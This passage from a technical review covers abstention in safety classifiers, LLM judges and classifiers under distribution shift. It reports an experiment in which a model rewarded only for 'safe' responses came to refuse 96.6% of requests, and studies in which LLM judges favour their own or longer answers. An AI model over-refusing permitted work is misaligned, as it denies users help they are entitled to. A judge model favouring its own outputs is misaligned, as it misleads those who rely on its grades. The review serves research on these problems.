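The Qwen team's experiments show why training needs to reward helpfulness as well as safety. When the team rewarded a small language model only for responses that Qwen3Guard labelled "safe", the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. "Controversial" responses earned nothing, so the model had a strong incentive to refuse. A model trained with a reward that also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals had a refusal rate of 5.3%. One automated judge rated 98.1% of its responses safe, but another rated only 86.5% safe. The test set had 2,000 harmful requests and 210 harmless ones, and the team reports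 no separate refusal rate for the harmless ones.

### A question or a second classifier

A clarifying question can help if the user has information that would change the verdict. If someone asks how to get into a locked phone, whether the system should help may depend on whose phone it is. But the system usually cannot check the reply, and a user with a harmful purpose can lie. Clarifying questions therefore work better for unclear wording than for hidden intentions.

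A stronger classifier can help if the first one misclassified the content, but it cannot determine which policy an operator should have. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) used three language models from different companies to label 32,460 conversations. The models' labels for safety or type of harm differed in 12,327 conversations (38%), and human annotators settled those cases.

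Mo and colleagues also built a system that sends conversations to specialised classifiers, such as those for cybersecurity and physical harm. It chooses classifiers by the topic of the conversation, not by how uncertain it is that the conversation is safe. Its largest version correctly judged whether a conversation was safe in 89.2% of cases, compared with 89.0% for a single Qwen3Guard model trained on the same data. The specialised classifiers were slightly better at naming the type of harm.

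### When human review is worth the cost

Platforms can also send doubtful cases to human moderators. Hu sent for review the half of the items on which each model was least confident. Gemma's error rate fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on those that remained. OLMo's fell only from about 32% to 24.7%, although its probabilities were the best calibrated of the five models in Hu's main ranking. As with other classifiers, the benefit depends on how well a model's confidence separates its errors from its correct answers.

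Reviewing half of all content would be expensive. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small second model to predict when a language model's moderation decision is wrong. The second model uses the language model's probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it labelled the case inconclusive. They tested it on written posts and short videos, where a delay for human review matters less than in a live chat.

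Without human review, GPT-4o-mini's decisions on posts had an estimated cost of $127. A simple cut-off on the model's highest probability sent 38% of cases to moderators and raised the cost to $138. The second model sent only 16% and reduced the cost to $38. The results on videos were less consistent. With one Gemini model, for example, the simple cut-off raised the cost from $42 to $80, and the second model raised it to $45.

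The reported saving of 70% on posts is too high because the cost formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. It leaves the error's cost out of the total and then subtracts that cost as well. Bachar and colleagues assume that a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an error. The second model sent 148 cases to review, which cost as much as about 95 errors. The test set contained 150 errors, so catching all of them would have saved at most 37%.

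With that penalty for review, a system following Chow's rule would never send a case to review, because abstaining on a yes-or-no question is worthwhile only if its penalty is less than half that of an error. Review makes sense when its penalty is lower or when errors are more serious.

Bachar and colleagues also let the language model give two kinds of undecided answer. "Inconclusive evidence" means something is missing or unclear, such as part of a video's transcript, and these cases go to senior moderators. "Inconclusive definition" means the policy does not cover the case, so the people who write the policy should clarify it. Unlike a moderator's decision, a clarification could settle many similar cases at once. The two answers made up less than 5% of the data, but removing them from the second model's inputs clearly raised costs for two of the Gemini models.

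## When should an automated evaluator give no verdict?

The two automated judges in the Qwen team's experiment disagreed on more than a tenth of the responses. Such judges are usually language models instructed to assess another model's output. Some grade a single answer, for instance as right or wrong, while others compare two answers to the same question and name the better one. Developers use the verdicts to rank models and reward them in training, because human graders are too slow and expensive for millions of answers.

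When a judge compares two answers, its score is the probability that answer A is better than answer B. A wins if the score is above the undecided band, B wins if it is below, and the judge gives no verdict if it is inside.

### Ties, missing verdicts and split opinions

An evaluator comparing two answers should give no verdict when it cannot tell which is better, as with two long proofs that it cannot check. One proof may well be right and the other wrong, so calling them a tie could be a mistake. A tie is a definite verdict. If both answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" are "Canberra", the evaluator can be certain that neither is better.

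People may also disagree about which answer in a pair is better. If one answer is brief and the other is friendly, users may be split evenly between them, and a judge that predicted that split perfectly would still report 0.5.

A judge that can only answer A or B turns all of these cases into wins. Suppose that a judge with four possible answers compares two models on 100 questions. It reports 40 wins for A, 20 for B, 25 ties and 15 cases without a verdict. Model A's win rate depends on what happens to the last 40 cases:

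| Treatment of the 40 cases without a winner | A's win rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 40/60 = 66.7% |
| Count ties as half a win and leave out the rest | 52.5/85 = 61.8% |
| Force a choice, and the judge splits them evenly | 60/100 = 60% |
| Force a choice, and the judge picks the longer answer (A's in 30 cases) | 70/100 = 70% |
| Force a choice, and the judge picks the first answer (always A's) | 80/100 = 80% |
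| Force a choice, and the judge picks the first answer (always B's) | 40/100 = 40% |

Showing the answers in random order would bring the last two figures to about 60% but would not remove a preference for longer answers. Readers need all four counts to calculate these rates, as they do with inconclusive verdicts in forensic studies.

### Escalating to a stronger judge

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a system that abstains when its judges are unlikely to agree with people. The system needs a good measure of confidence, which the usual methods did not provide. GPT-4-turbo agreed with people in 72.4% of its comparisons of chat answers. Its calibration error was about 22 percentage points, whether the researchers used the probability of its verdict or asked it to state its confidence.

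Their alternative, "simulated annotators", runs the judge several times on the same pair. Each run includes a few of one person's past choices for the judge to imitate, and the program averages the resulting probabilities. If five runs give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.7. On the chat answers, this method reduced the calibration error to 9.5 points.

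When Jung and colleagues replaced the choices in the examples with random ones, the error was still only 11.3 points. Most of the gain therefore came from running the judge with several sets of examples, and only a small part came from imitating people's real preferences.

In most of the tests, the researchers used 500 human-labelled comparisons to set the cut-offs, following the ordered testing described for classifiers. The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement with the majority of human raters. There is then a 90% probability that the verdicts the system gives will meet the target on similar data.

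A small model, Mistral-7B, judges each pair first. If its confidence is too low, GPT-3.5-turbo judges the pair, and then GPT-4-turbo if necessary. If GPT-4-turbo's confidence is also too low, the system gives no verdict. These are the results over 1,000 random divisions of the data into labelled cases and test cases:

| Task | Target agreement | Coverage | Divisions that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
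| Summaries | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chat answers | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chat answers, one simulated annotator | 80% | 77.6% | 90.5% |

GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on only 77.8% of the chat comparisons when it judged all of them. Taking its confidence at face value did not work either. On the summaries, accepting every verdict with a confidence of at least 0.9 gave 89.6% coverage but met the 90% target in only 42.0% of the divisions.

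Simulating more annotators requires more calls to the judges. With five simulated annotators, the system cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every chat comparison. With one, it cost 0.66 times as much, and coverage at the 85% target fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

Jung and colleagues also collected three to five human opinions on each chat comparison. On average, 90.2% of people sided with the majority where the system gave a verdict and 81.5% did where it abstained, so the system tended to abstain where people disagreed more. The 81.5% may overstate how much people agreed, because the majority's share would average 75% even if three people chose at random.

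Even if a judge's disagreement with people is limited, its ranking of models can still be biased. Suppose that people prefer model A's answers to model B's in 52% of cases and the judge disagrees with them in 10%. If every disagreement favours B, A's measured win rate is 42%, so A appears to lose even though people prefer it.

### Asking in both orders

A judge may favour whichever answer comes first. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) therefore shows the judge each pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities that A is better. If the probability is 0.95 with A first and 0.15 with A second, the average is 0.55. A system that showed the pair only once, with A first, might have accepted the 0.95.

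SCOPE converts the average, p, into an uncertainty score:

uncertainty = −[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

The score peaks at 0.69 when p is 0.5. With a limit of 0.5 on this score, the verdict is undecided when p is between about 0.2 and 0.8, so the rule is again a single threshold with two symmetrical cut-offs.

To choose the limit, SCOPE uses labelled comparisons. If α is the permitted error rate, n the number of accepted verdicts and w the number of wrong ones among them, it takes the loosest limit for which

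n ≥ (w + 1) / α

For a 10% error rate, SCOPE needs ten accepted verdicts with no errors, or 110 with ten errors. The test for classifiers would need 29 with no errors at 95% confidence. SCOPE needs fewer because its guarantee, like that of conformal prediction, holds only on average.

Badshah and colleagues tested four judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters on three collections of human preferences. The smallest judge was right on only 73% to 76% of the comparisons when it was given each pair once and never abstained. When the permitted error rate was 10%, SCOPE's actual error rate averaged 9.7% to 9.9%, and it accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as simpler methods.

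The average does not show why a pair is undecided. A judge that gives 0.55 in both orders has the same average as one that gives 0.95 and 0.15, although only the second is sensitive to position. The method also misses mistakes that the judge makes confidently in both orders.

The researchers removed all ties from these tests, and Jung and colleagues left them out when comparing measures of confidence. Someone using an evaluator on new pairs cannot remove the ties first, because nobody has yet labelled those pairs. On a dataset that included ties, GPT-4-turbo agreed with people only 63.2% of the time when it judged every case, and Jung and colleagues suggest that the extra "tie" label may be why.

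### Choosing among many answers

When a judge has to pick the best of many answers, it divides a total probability of 1 among them, so its confidence can become a poor guide to whether people agree with its choice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, measured this effect by comparing 20 confidence cut-offs in pairs and counting how often the stricter one gave lower agreement. This share is 0 for an ideal measure of confidence and about 0.5 for a useless one. When Qwen2.5-72B judged summaries, the share rose from 0.14 with five candidates to 0.34 with 20. It reached 0.46 when Llama-3-8B judged chat answers.

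Their system therefore works in two stages. It first shortlists the judge's top candidates, making the list long enough that in, say, 90% of cases it includes the answer people preferred. It then picks the leading candidate if that candidate outscores the runner-up by a large enough margin, and otherwise gives no verdict. In either stage, a stricter cut-off gave lower agreement in at most 8% of the pairs.

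If α is the permitted rate at which the shortlist misses the preferred answer, and ε the permitted error rate when the shortlist contains it, the guaranteed agreement is

(1 − α) × (1 − ε)

Two limits of 10% therefore guarantee only 81%. An owner who wants 90% has to set both limits at about 5%.

The guarantee also assumes that the shortlist does not miss the preferred answer more often when the margin is large. Li and colleagues support this assumption with data but do not prove it. Suppose the shortlist misses the preferred answer in 10% of all cases and the system accepts half of the cases. If all the misses are in accepted cases, the miss rate among those cases is 20%.

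They tested the system with nine judges on four datasets, using 5, 10 and 20 candidates. They report that it met its targets more often than a one-stage system and gave a verdict in substantially more cases. However, it assumes every question has exactly one best answer, so if 10 of 20 candidates give the same correct date, it has to treat nine of them as wrong.

### Searching before abstaining

If the judge lacks a fact, further evidence may settle the case. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, describe a system that grades factual answers as right or wrong without a reference answer. The judge first grades the answer using what it learned in training. If its uncertainty is too high, the system searches the web for the question, adds the top results to the judge's prompt and has it grade the answer again. If uncertainty then exceeds a second cut-off, the system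 abstains and flags the case for human review. The last stage of Yao's sequential scheme, by contrast, allows only definite answers.

Badshah and colleagues tested judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters on 2,000 questions from each of four collections. With the largest judge and a target error rate of 20%, about 45% of the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA needed no search. They report that the combined system had substantially higher coverage than judges that used only memory or only search results, while keeping to the target error rate.

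Their proof applies to a single pair of cut-offs, but the system tries many pairs on the same labelled cases and keeps the one with the highest coverage. They therefore also report a stricter version with the usual correction for testing several cut-offs. With 100 possible values for each cut-off, there are 10,000 pairs. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 20% would then take at least 55 error-free accepted verdicts, compared with 14 for a single pair.

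### A judge that is confident at chance level

Escalation works only if a judge tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, using JEV, a commercial service from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each possible verdict and no explanation. The researchers, who work at Carnegie Mellon University, could test JEV only from outside and could not rule out that its training data included the test questions. OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra was the main comparison, gave them free credits for its models.

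The researchers' system accepted JEV's verdict if JEV's confidence was at least 0.9 and otherwise used GPT-6 Astra's. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgements and GPT-6 Astra about $12. The researchers tested the system on 1,610 comparisons that they had not used to choose the cut-off, and it sent 31.5% of them to GPT-6 Astra. Overall, the system was right on 93.4% of the comparisons, against 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the price.

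The saving was smaller on two sets of harder comparisons, where JEV alone was right 76.1% of the time. With stricter cut-offs, the system sent 74% of these comparisons to GPT-6 Astra and matched its accuracy of 90.2%, but cost only a quarter less than using GPT-6 Astra for all of them. The system defers but does not abstain, because GPT-6 Astra's verdict is always final.

Li and colleagues recommend choosing the cut-off with about 100 labelled cases from the task at hand. In simulations, they allowed the system's accuracy to fall up to two percentage points below GPT-6 Astra's. When they chose the cut-off using the measured loss in accuracy, the actual loss exceeded two points in 40% to 50% of trials. Using a cautious estimate of the loss instead reduced that share to about 5%.

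Confidence failed completely on 200 free-text responses. The judges had to decide whether each response contained invented information, without a document to check it against. The sample was balanced, so guessing would be right about half the time:

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| JEV | 53.5% | 91% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.0% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 96% |

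JEV's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones, so no confidence cut-off would have helped. The same judges agreed with 69% to 70% of the labels on summaries they could check against the original documents. Those summaries also differed in content and in the source of their labels, so the lack of a document may not be the only reason for the poor results.

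### Do judges abstain when they should?

A judge's instructions can also offer "abstain" as an answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine language models graded five answers to each of 3,800 German medical questions, with a reference answer for guidance. They could choose "correct", "incorrect" or, if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer confidently, "abstain".

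The table shows how often some of the graders abstained on the questions that physicians rated easiest and hardest. The last column gives their agreement with the physicians' consensus on a core set of 200 questions, leaving out abstentions:

| Grader | Abstained, easiest | Abstained, hardest | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 2.7% (median) | 13.7% (median) | 88.3% (mean) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 87.8% |
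| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 1.4% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9% | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.5% | 69.2% |

Seven of the nine models abstained on at most 0.51% of all answers. They may not have needed to abstain as often as the physicians, because a neurologist may lack the expertise to grade an answer about a childhood illness, while a language model's training covers both fields. But Gemini 3 Flash disagreed with the consensus on about 12% of the answers in the core set and flagged none of them. Qwen3-4B did abstain, but less often on the hardest questions than on the easiest.

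Overall agreement can also hide favouritism. Four of the five models that graded their own answers rated them 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than models from other families did. If a judge confidently favours its own answers, a confidence cut-off will not remove the bias.

### Agreement and correctness

The guarantees for comparisons limit how often a judge disagrees with people, who can themselves be wrong. This matters when the judge compares proofs, computer programs or medical answers, because people may prefer an incorrect one. It doesn't matter if the question is which summary readers prefer, since their preference is the standard.

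In the JEV study, a researcher re-examined disputed cases without seeing the original labels or the judges' verdicts. The cases included 26 factual answers on which both JEV and GPT-6 Astra had disagreed with the label. Li and colleagues report that the evidence did not support the label in 24 of them, so the judges had mostly been right on these answers, although they were marked wrong.

Wrong labels also distort the cut-off. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, a judge that is always right will appear to be wrong 5% of the time. An owner who permits at most 5% disagreement will then usually find that no cut-off meets that limit.

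If people and the judge make the same mistakes, as they could if both favour polished writing, the cut-off will be too loose. JEV chose the right answer in 85.4% of pairs written in the same style, but in only 76.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. If the human labels had favoured elaborate answers too, many of these errors would have counted as correct verdicts.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* compares verdicts with reference answers rather than with preferences. But Badshah and colleagues still use a program to check whether an answer matches the reference, by exact wording, overlapping words or another language model, and each method can misjudge a correct answer that uses different words.

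### Ignorance or disagreement?

When experts disagree, there may be no single correct label. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, argues that an LLM judge should instead predict how expert opinion is divided. Uncertainty about a verdict can come from real disagreement among the experts or from the judge's ignorance of their views, and collecting more expert labels reduces only the second kind.

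Lail, of Composo AI, counts the judge's prediction as a certain number of expert labels and adds the actual labels to them. Suppose each prediction counts as four labels, and the judge predicts an even split for each of two pairs of answers, which gives two labels to each side. One pair has no expert labels, so its count stays at 2 to 2. The other has 16, evenly divided, so its count is 10 to 10.

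The estimate is 50% for both pairs, so they tie in a ranking by total uncertainty. However, one more vote for A would raise the estimate to 3/5 (60%) for the unlabelled pair but only to 11/21 (52%) for the other. An expert's judgement is therefore more useful on the unlabelled pair.

Lail tested the method against a known truth by giving the language model GPT-5.6-terra descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice and asking it to predict the results of 100 rolls. The randomness of each die stood for disagreement among experts. The estimate of ignorance had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the die's randomness.

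The model's stated confidence was misleading. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description gave no information and 0.4 when the description gave only a weak hint, although the predictions were about equally wrong. Perhaps the model assumed a die was fair unless the description suggested otherwise.

A second test used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with labels from 100 people. Lail compared ways of choosing a tenth of the pairs for further labelling. Choosing by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest labels did almost as well, removing 14.3 units of error compared with 15.0. The judge's predictions were about equally trustworthy for all the pairs, so the differences in ignorance came mostly from the number of labels.

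An evaluator could use this distinction to decide what to report. If it lacks information about what experts think, it should give no verdict until a better judge, a search or an expert can help. If 100 experts have already divided 50 to 50, it should report the split, because giving no verdict would hide a known result.

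## What happens when the data change?

Experts' labels cover only the cases they saw. A system may later receive different cases, a change called distribution shift. This shift can make an old cut-off wrong, as it did when Tacheny applied calibrated similarity scores to sentence pairs that people had rated under different instructions. It can also introduce unfamiliar cases that fall outside the undecided band, like the lorry shown to a classifier of cats and dogs.

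### A lump of 120 millimetres

Suppose that a classifier judges from its width alone whether a lump is malignant ("like") or benign ("unlike"). It uses logistic regression, which converts a measurement into a probability along an S-shaped curve:

probability of malignancy = 1 / (1 + e^(−(width − 12)))

All the lumps in the training data were between 4 and 20 millimetres wide. With cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9, the undecided band runs from 9.8 to 14.2 millimetres:

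| Recorded width | Probability of malignancy | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 mm | 0.018 | unlike |
| 12 mm | 0.500 | undecided |
| 15 mm | 0.953 | like |
| 20 mm | 0.9997 | like |
| 120 mm | above 0.999999 | like |

If a nurse leaves out the decimal point in 12.0 and records 120, a case that should be undecided gets the most confident answer in the table. The probability depends only on the distance from 12 millimetres, so it keeps rising beyond the widest lump in the training data. Temperature scaling would not help much, because T = 2 lowers the exponent from 108 to 54, which still gives a probability of almost exactly 1.

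A classifier that confidently calls a very wide lump malignant may be right, but training data with no lumps near that width cannot justify near-certainty. The owner could add a separate rule that abstains on any width outside 4 to 20 millimetres. Such a rule is harder to write for many measurements at once. A height of 190 centimetres and a weight of 45 kilograms may each be within the range of the training data, even though no patient had both.

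### Moons, corrupted photographs and another hospital

Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers under three kinds of shift. The first used "two moons", an artificial dataset whose two classes form interlocking crescents. The researchers sheared the test points, rotated them by 30 degrees or moved them 1 unit to the right and 0.5 down, without changing their labels. The second used CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, at increasing severity. The third used Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting cancer in tissue slides, with test slides from a different hospital system than the training slides.

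As the shifts grew stronger, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below the best possible curve. Rabanser and Papernot plot the drop without stating its size. They conclude that the classifiers became confidently wrong, so abstaining no longer separated easy cases from hard ones.

The moons show how this can happen. In the usual version of the dataset, moving the points takes (−0.87, 0.5), in the middle of one crescent, to (0.13, 0), in the middle of the other. The classifier has seen many training points near (0.13, 0), all from the other class, so it confidently misclassifies the moved point. A check for unfamiliar inputs would not catch this error either.

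However, a wider gap does not prove that the confidence ranking got worse, because the gap also depends on accuracy. A classifier that abstains at random has an average gap of about 5 percentage points if it is right 95% of the time, and 25 points if it is right 70% of the time. Some of the drop may therefore come from the extra errors.

### Why an old guarantee lapses

A guarantee can fail even if every new case is of a familiar kind. Take the earlier example of a program that is wrong on 0.5% of the clear photographs it accepts and 8% of the blurred ones, and suppose that it accepts 90% of all clear photographs and 45% of all blurred ones. The owner tests it on 3,000 photographs, two-thirds of them clear, and then moves the camera to a darker entrance, where only one-third are clear:

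| | Old entrance | New entrance |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photographs accepted | 1,800 | 900 |
| Blurred photographs accepted | 450 | 900 |
| Expected errors | 45 | 76.5 |
| Coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Selective risk | 2.0% | 4.25% |

The program is as good as before on each kind of photograph, and it abstains more often at the new entrance. Its selective risk still more than doubles, because half of the photographs it accepts are now blurred. A larger test at the old entrance would only have measured the 2% more precisely.

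If the owner knows the new mix of photographs, they can estimate the new risk without any new labels. Weighting the two old error rates by the new numbers of accepted photographs gives 4.25%. The owner could then abstain on every blurred photograph, which would lower the risk to 0.5% and coverage to 30%. Rabanser and Papernot recommend this kind of reweighting, along with statistical tests that compare old and new inputs. Reweighting works only if the old data include enough examples of each kind of photograph and the error rate within each kind stays the same.

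Coverage alone is an unreliable sign that the data have changed. It falls in this example, but it would rise if a clinic's software dropped the decimal point from every lump's width, because the classifier would give confident answers even for lumps it would otherwise leave undecided.

### Adjusting the cut-off from feedback

*Selective question answering under domain shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) was an early study of this problem in question answering. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, cite it among methods that abstain when uncertainty exceeds a cut-off but give no formal guarantee on the error rate. Their method, ExAUL, keeps adjusting the cut-off while the system is in use. It needs only a signal such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer the system gives.

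ExAUL has 1,000 candidate cut-offs, each with a weight. For every question it draws one at random, with heavier cut-offs more likely, and gives the language model's answer if the model's confidence reaches that cut-off. It then lowers the weights of cut-offs that would have led to a loss. For a stream of 30,000 questions and a 10% limit on selective risk, the losses are:

- right answer: 0
- wrong answer: 0.994
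- abstention: 0.105

The penalty for abstaining is thus about 10.6% of the penalty for a wrong answer. This is close to Chow's rule with that penalty set just above the permitted error rate.

One response from the user provides information about many cut-offs. Suppose the model's confidence is 0.7 and ExAUL draws a cut-off of 0.6. It answers, and the feedback applies to every cut-off up to 0.7, since all of them would have given the same answer. If it draws 0.8, it abstains and gets no feedback on whether the answer was right. But every cut-off above 0.7 would have abstained too, so it can update those. An older method that updates only the cut-off it draws learns much more slowly.

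Lee and colleagues tested both methods with GPT-5.4 on a stream that switched from 15,000 questions in TriviaQA to 15,000 in Natural Questions, a harder collection of factual questions. With the limit on selective risk set at 10%, the older method's risk rose sharply after the switch, while ExAUL's stayed under control. In a simulated conversation whose topic kept changing, ExAUL brought selective risk down to about 11% after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19% for a system that always answered.

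Lower risk requires more abstention. Lee and colleagues show the abstentions after the switch only in a graph, but they give figures for a test in which ExAUL judged individual claims from longer answers. Without abstention, 47.8% of the claims were wrong. With a limit of 30%, ExAUL reduced this to 25.4% but withheld 68% of the claims. Abstention also increased when a stream switched from general questions to medical ones.

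### Limits on what feedback can do

ExAUL does not require the owner to know how the data will change, but it does require feedback throughout, and the settings behind its guarantee depend on the planned length of the stream. In the experiments, a smaller language model, GPT-5.4-nano, provided the feedback by comparing each answer with the reference answer. Its judgements matched human ones on about 92% of some 4,300 responses. When the researchers introduced further mistakes by flipping up to 10% of the labels, selective risk exceeded a 20% limit by at most 0.8 percentage points. With 20% flipped, it exceeded the limit by at most 2.9 points.

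The guarantee is loose for short streams. Suppose ExAUL answers 60% of 30,000 questions with a selective-risk limit of 10%. The formula then ensures, with 95% confidence, only that selective risk is at most about 22%. For 3 million questions, the bound would be about 11%.

The guarantee also covers the stream as a whole. Lee and colleagues varied the share of Natural Questions in streams of 60,000 questions, again with GPT-5.4 and a limit of 10%. These are the selective risks:

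| Share of Natural Questions | Both collections mixed throughout | TriviaQA first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 8.3% |
| 60% | 10.5% | 9.3% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 11.1% |

About 16% to 21% of the answers to Natural Questions were wrong whatever the mix, compared with 5% to 7% for TriviaQA. The overall error rate therefore rose with the share of harder questions, much as it did at the darker entrance. Even when the overall rate was within the limit, someone who asked only the harder questions would have seen an error rate well above the limit.

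Sometimes no cut-off can meet the limit. ExAUL's main confidence score measures how well an answer agrees with five other answers from the same model, so many answers tie at the highest possible score. On Natural Questions, 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers did, and 14.8% of those were wrong. A cut-off must accept all of these tied answers or none, so if the owner sets a limit below 14.8%, ExAUL drifts towards abstaining on everything. The owner then needs a better confidence score, because more feedback cannot separate the tied answers.

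### Using the new inputs without their labels

Feedback comes only after the system has made some mistakes. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduce a method that instead looks at a batch of new inputs before answering any of them. They call the approach PQ learning, where P is the source of the old data and Q the source of the new. The program receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It produces a classifier and a rule for which inputs to answer, and with high probability the following should hold:

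(share of P it abstains on) + (share of Q it answers wrongly) ≤ ε

The second term is the generalised risk behind the AUGRC, so it can be low even when selective risk is high.

The first term may look odd, since the owner presumably cares more about abstentions on the new data. But no method can promise to answer inputs that have nothing in common with the old ones. Goldwasser and colleagues instead show that

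share of Q abstained on ≤ share of P abstained on + distance between P and Q

The distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same set of inputs. It runs from 0 to 1. If 30% of new photographs come from an unfamiliar kind of camera and the rest resemble the old ones, the distance is at most 0.3. A classifier that abstains on 2% of the old data then abstains on at most 32% of the new. If P and Q do not overlap, the distance is 1 and the classifier may abstain on everything.

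The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier on the old examples. It then searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the old data but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. Since the old data give no evidence about which is right, Rejectron abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats the search until it finds no more such classifiers.

Rejectron draws its rivals from a class of rules that the owner specifies in advance, and this choice determines which unfamiliar inputs it can catch. Suppose that every training lump up to 11 millimetres was benign and every one from 13 to 20 was malignant. If the owner assumes that a single threshold separates the two, it must lie between 11 and 13, and Rejectron will abstain only in that gap. Every possible threshold makes a lump of 120 millimetres malignant, so Rejectron does not abstain on it. If the owner also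 allows rules in which lumps above some width are benign again, that upper limit could be anywhere above 20. Rejectron would then abstain on very wide lumps if the new data contained enough of them.

PQ learning also assumes that the same input always has the same right answer. The shifted moons break this assumption, because a point in the middle of one crescent now belongs to the other class. The missing decimal point also breaks it, because "120" now means 12 millimetres. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a filter for illegal images, where a change in the law can change the right answer for the same image.

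The method needs more data than ordinary learning. If d measures the complexity of the class of rules and n is the number of examples of each kind, the limit ε shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n). Halving ε takes about four times as many examples, compared with twice as many without a shift. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in general. They also show that if even the best rule in the class has an error rate of η on both sets of data, no method can guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below the order of √η, which is on the order of 10% when η is 1%.

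In one experiment, the old data were lower-case handwritten letters and the new data were a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. A variant of Rejectron that ignores the labels achieved high accuracy, and most of the letters it rejected were capitals. This variant works with any classifier, but it may abstain unnecessarily because it looks for inputs that differ from the old data, including ones the classifier would have labelled correctly.

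Examining inputs together can reveal a pattern that no single input shows. A classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 might score each COVID-19 scan as only slightly unusual, while hundreds of similar scans in one batch would stand out. But the first patients in the batch have to wait, or get an answer that the hospital later withdraws.

Goldwasser and colleagues advise against PQ learning where it would abstain more often for some groups of people than for others. If a face classifier's training data contain few dark-skinned faces, they recommend collecting more varied data or not using machine learning at all.

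An owner may prefer to set a penalty for abstaining, as in Chow's rule. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) develops an algorithm for a fixed penalty that is the same whether the input comes from P or Q. The algorithm can also achieve limits similar to those of PQ learning on average. A PQ learner used with a fixed penalty has a useful guarantee on the total loss, but not the best one.

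### Rejecting a whole batch

A more cautious system can accept or reject the new data as a whole. Researchers call this approach testable learning with distribution shift. The system must usually accept a batch that comes from the same source as the old data, and its error rate must be low on any batch it accepts. It can reject any batch that appears different.

A PQ learner can act as such a test. Suppose it abstains on at most 2% of old data and gives wrong answers on at most 2% of new data, and the owner rejects any batch in which it abstains on more than 3% of cases. If it abstains on 60 of 1,000 new cases, the owner rejects the batch. If it abstains on 25, the owner can accept the batch and use the classifier's answers for all 1,000 cases. At most 20 of the other 975 answers are wrong, so even if the classifier is wrong on all 25, the error rate is at most 4.5%.

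Like PQ learning, this test assumes that the class of possible rules is known and that the right answer for each case stays fixed. It is a poor choice for mixed data. If 900 cases are familiar and 100 are not, rejecting the batch leaves all 1,000 undecided, while a PQ learner might answer most of the 900. Rejecting everything makes more sense when the answers depend on one another, or when a large shift suggests that something, such as a scanner, is broken.

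A simple comparison of old and new inputs can raise a false alarm. If every photograph becomes slightly brighter, a statistical test will detect the change even if the classifier still classifies them all correctly. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) therefore builds on Rejectron to test for harmful shifts. "Covariate shift" means that the inputs change while the right answer for each input stays the same.

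### Knowing when to stop

A robot or self-driving car makes a series of decisions, and each one affects the situations it faces next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extended PQ learning to this setting. The program learns by imitating an expert, such as a driver. It has full records of the expert's situations and actions in the training environment, but only the situations from the new environment, as in dashcam footage that does not record how the driver turned the wheel.

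The program has to produce a policy, which chooses an action in each situation, and a rule for when to stop. Goel and colleagues require the policy to stop rarely in the training environment and to do almost as well as the expert in the new one until it stops. Without the first requirement, a car that never moves would be acceptable.

The SeqRejectron algorithm compares the chosen policy with a small set of "validators", other policies that also fit the expert's recorded actions. The car continues while all the validators agree with its policy and stops at the first disagreement. This is meant to stop the car before its policy departs from what the expert would have done.

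A small set is enough because of a symmetry argument. Suppose someone draws 20 policies at random from those that fit the records. On any given journey, the chance that a particular one disagrees with the car's policy before any of the other 19 does is at most 1 in 20. If the other 19 are the validators, the car would therefore stop too late for the twentieth on at most 5% of journeys. The expert's policy is not a random draw, but Goel and colleagues use a result from game theory to show that a suitable way of choosing the validators works whichever policy is the expert's.

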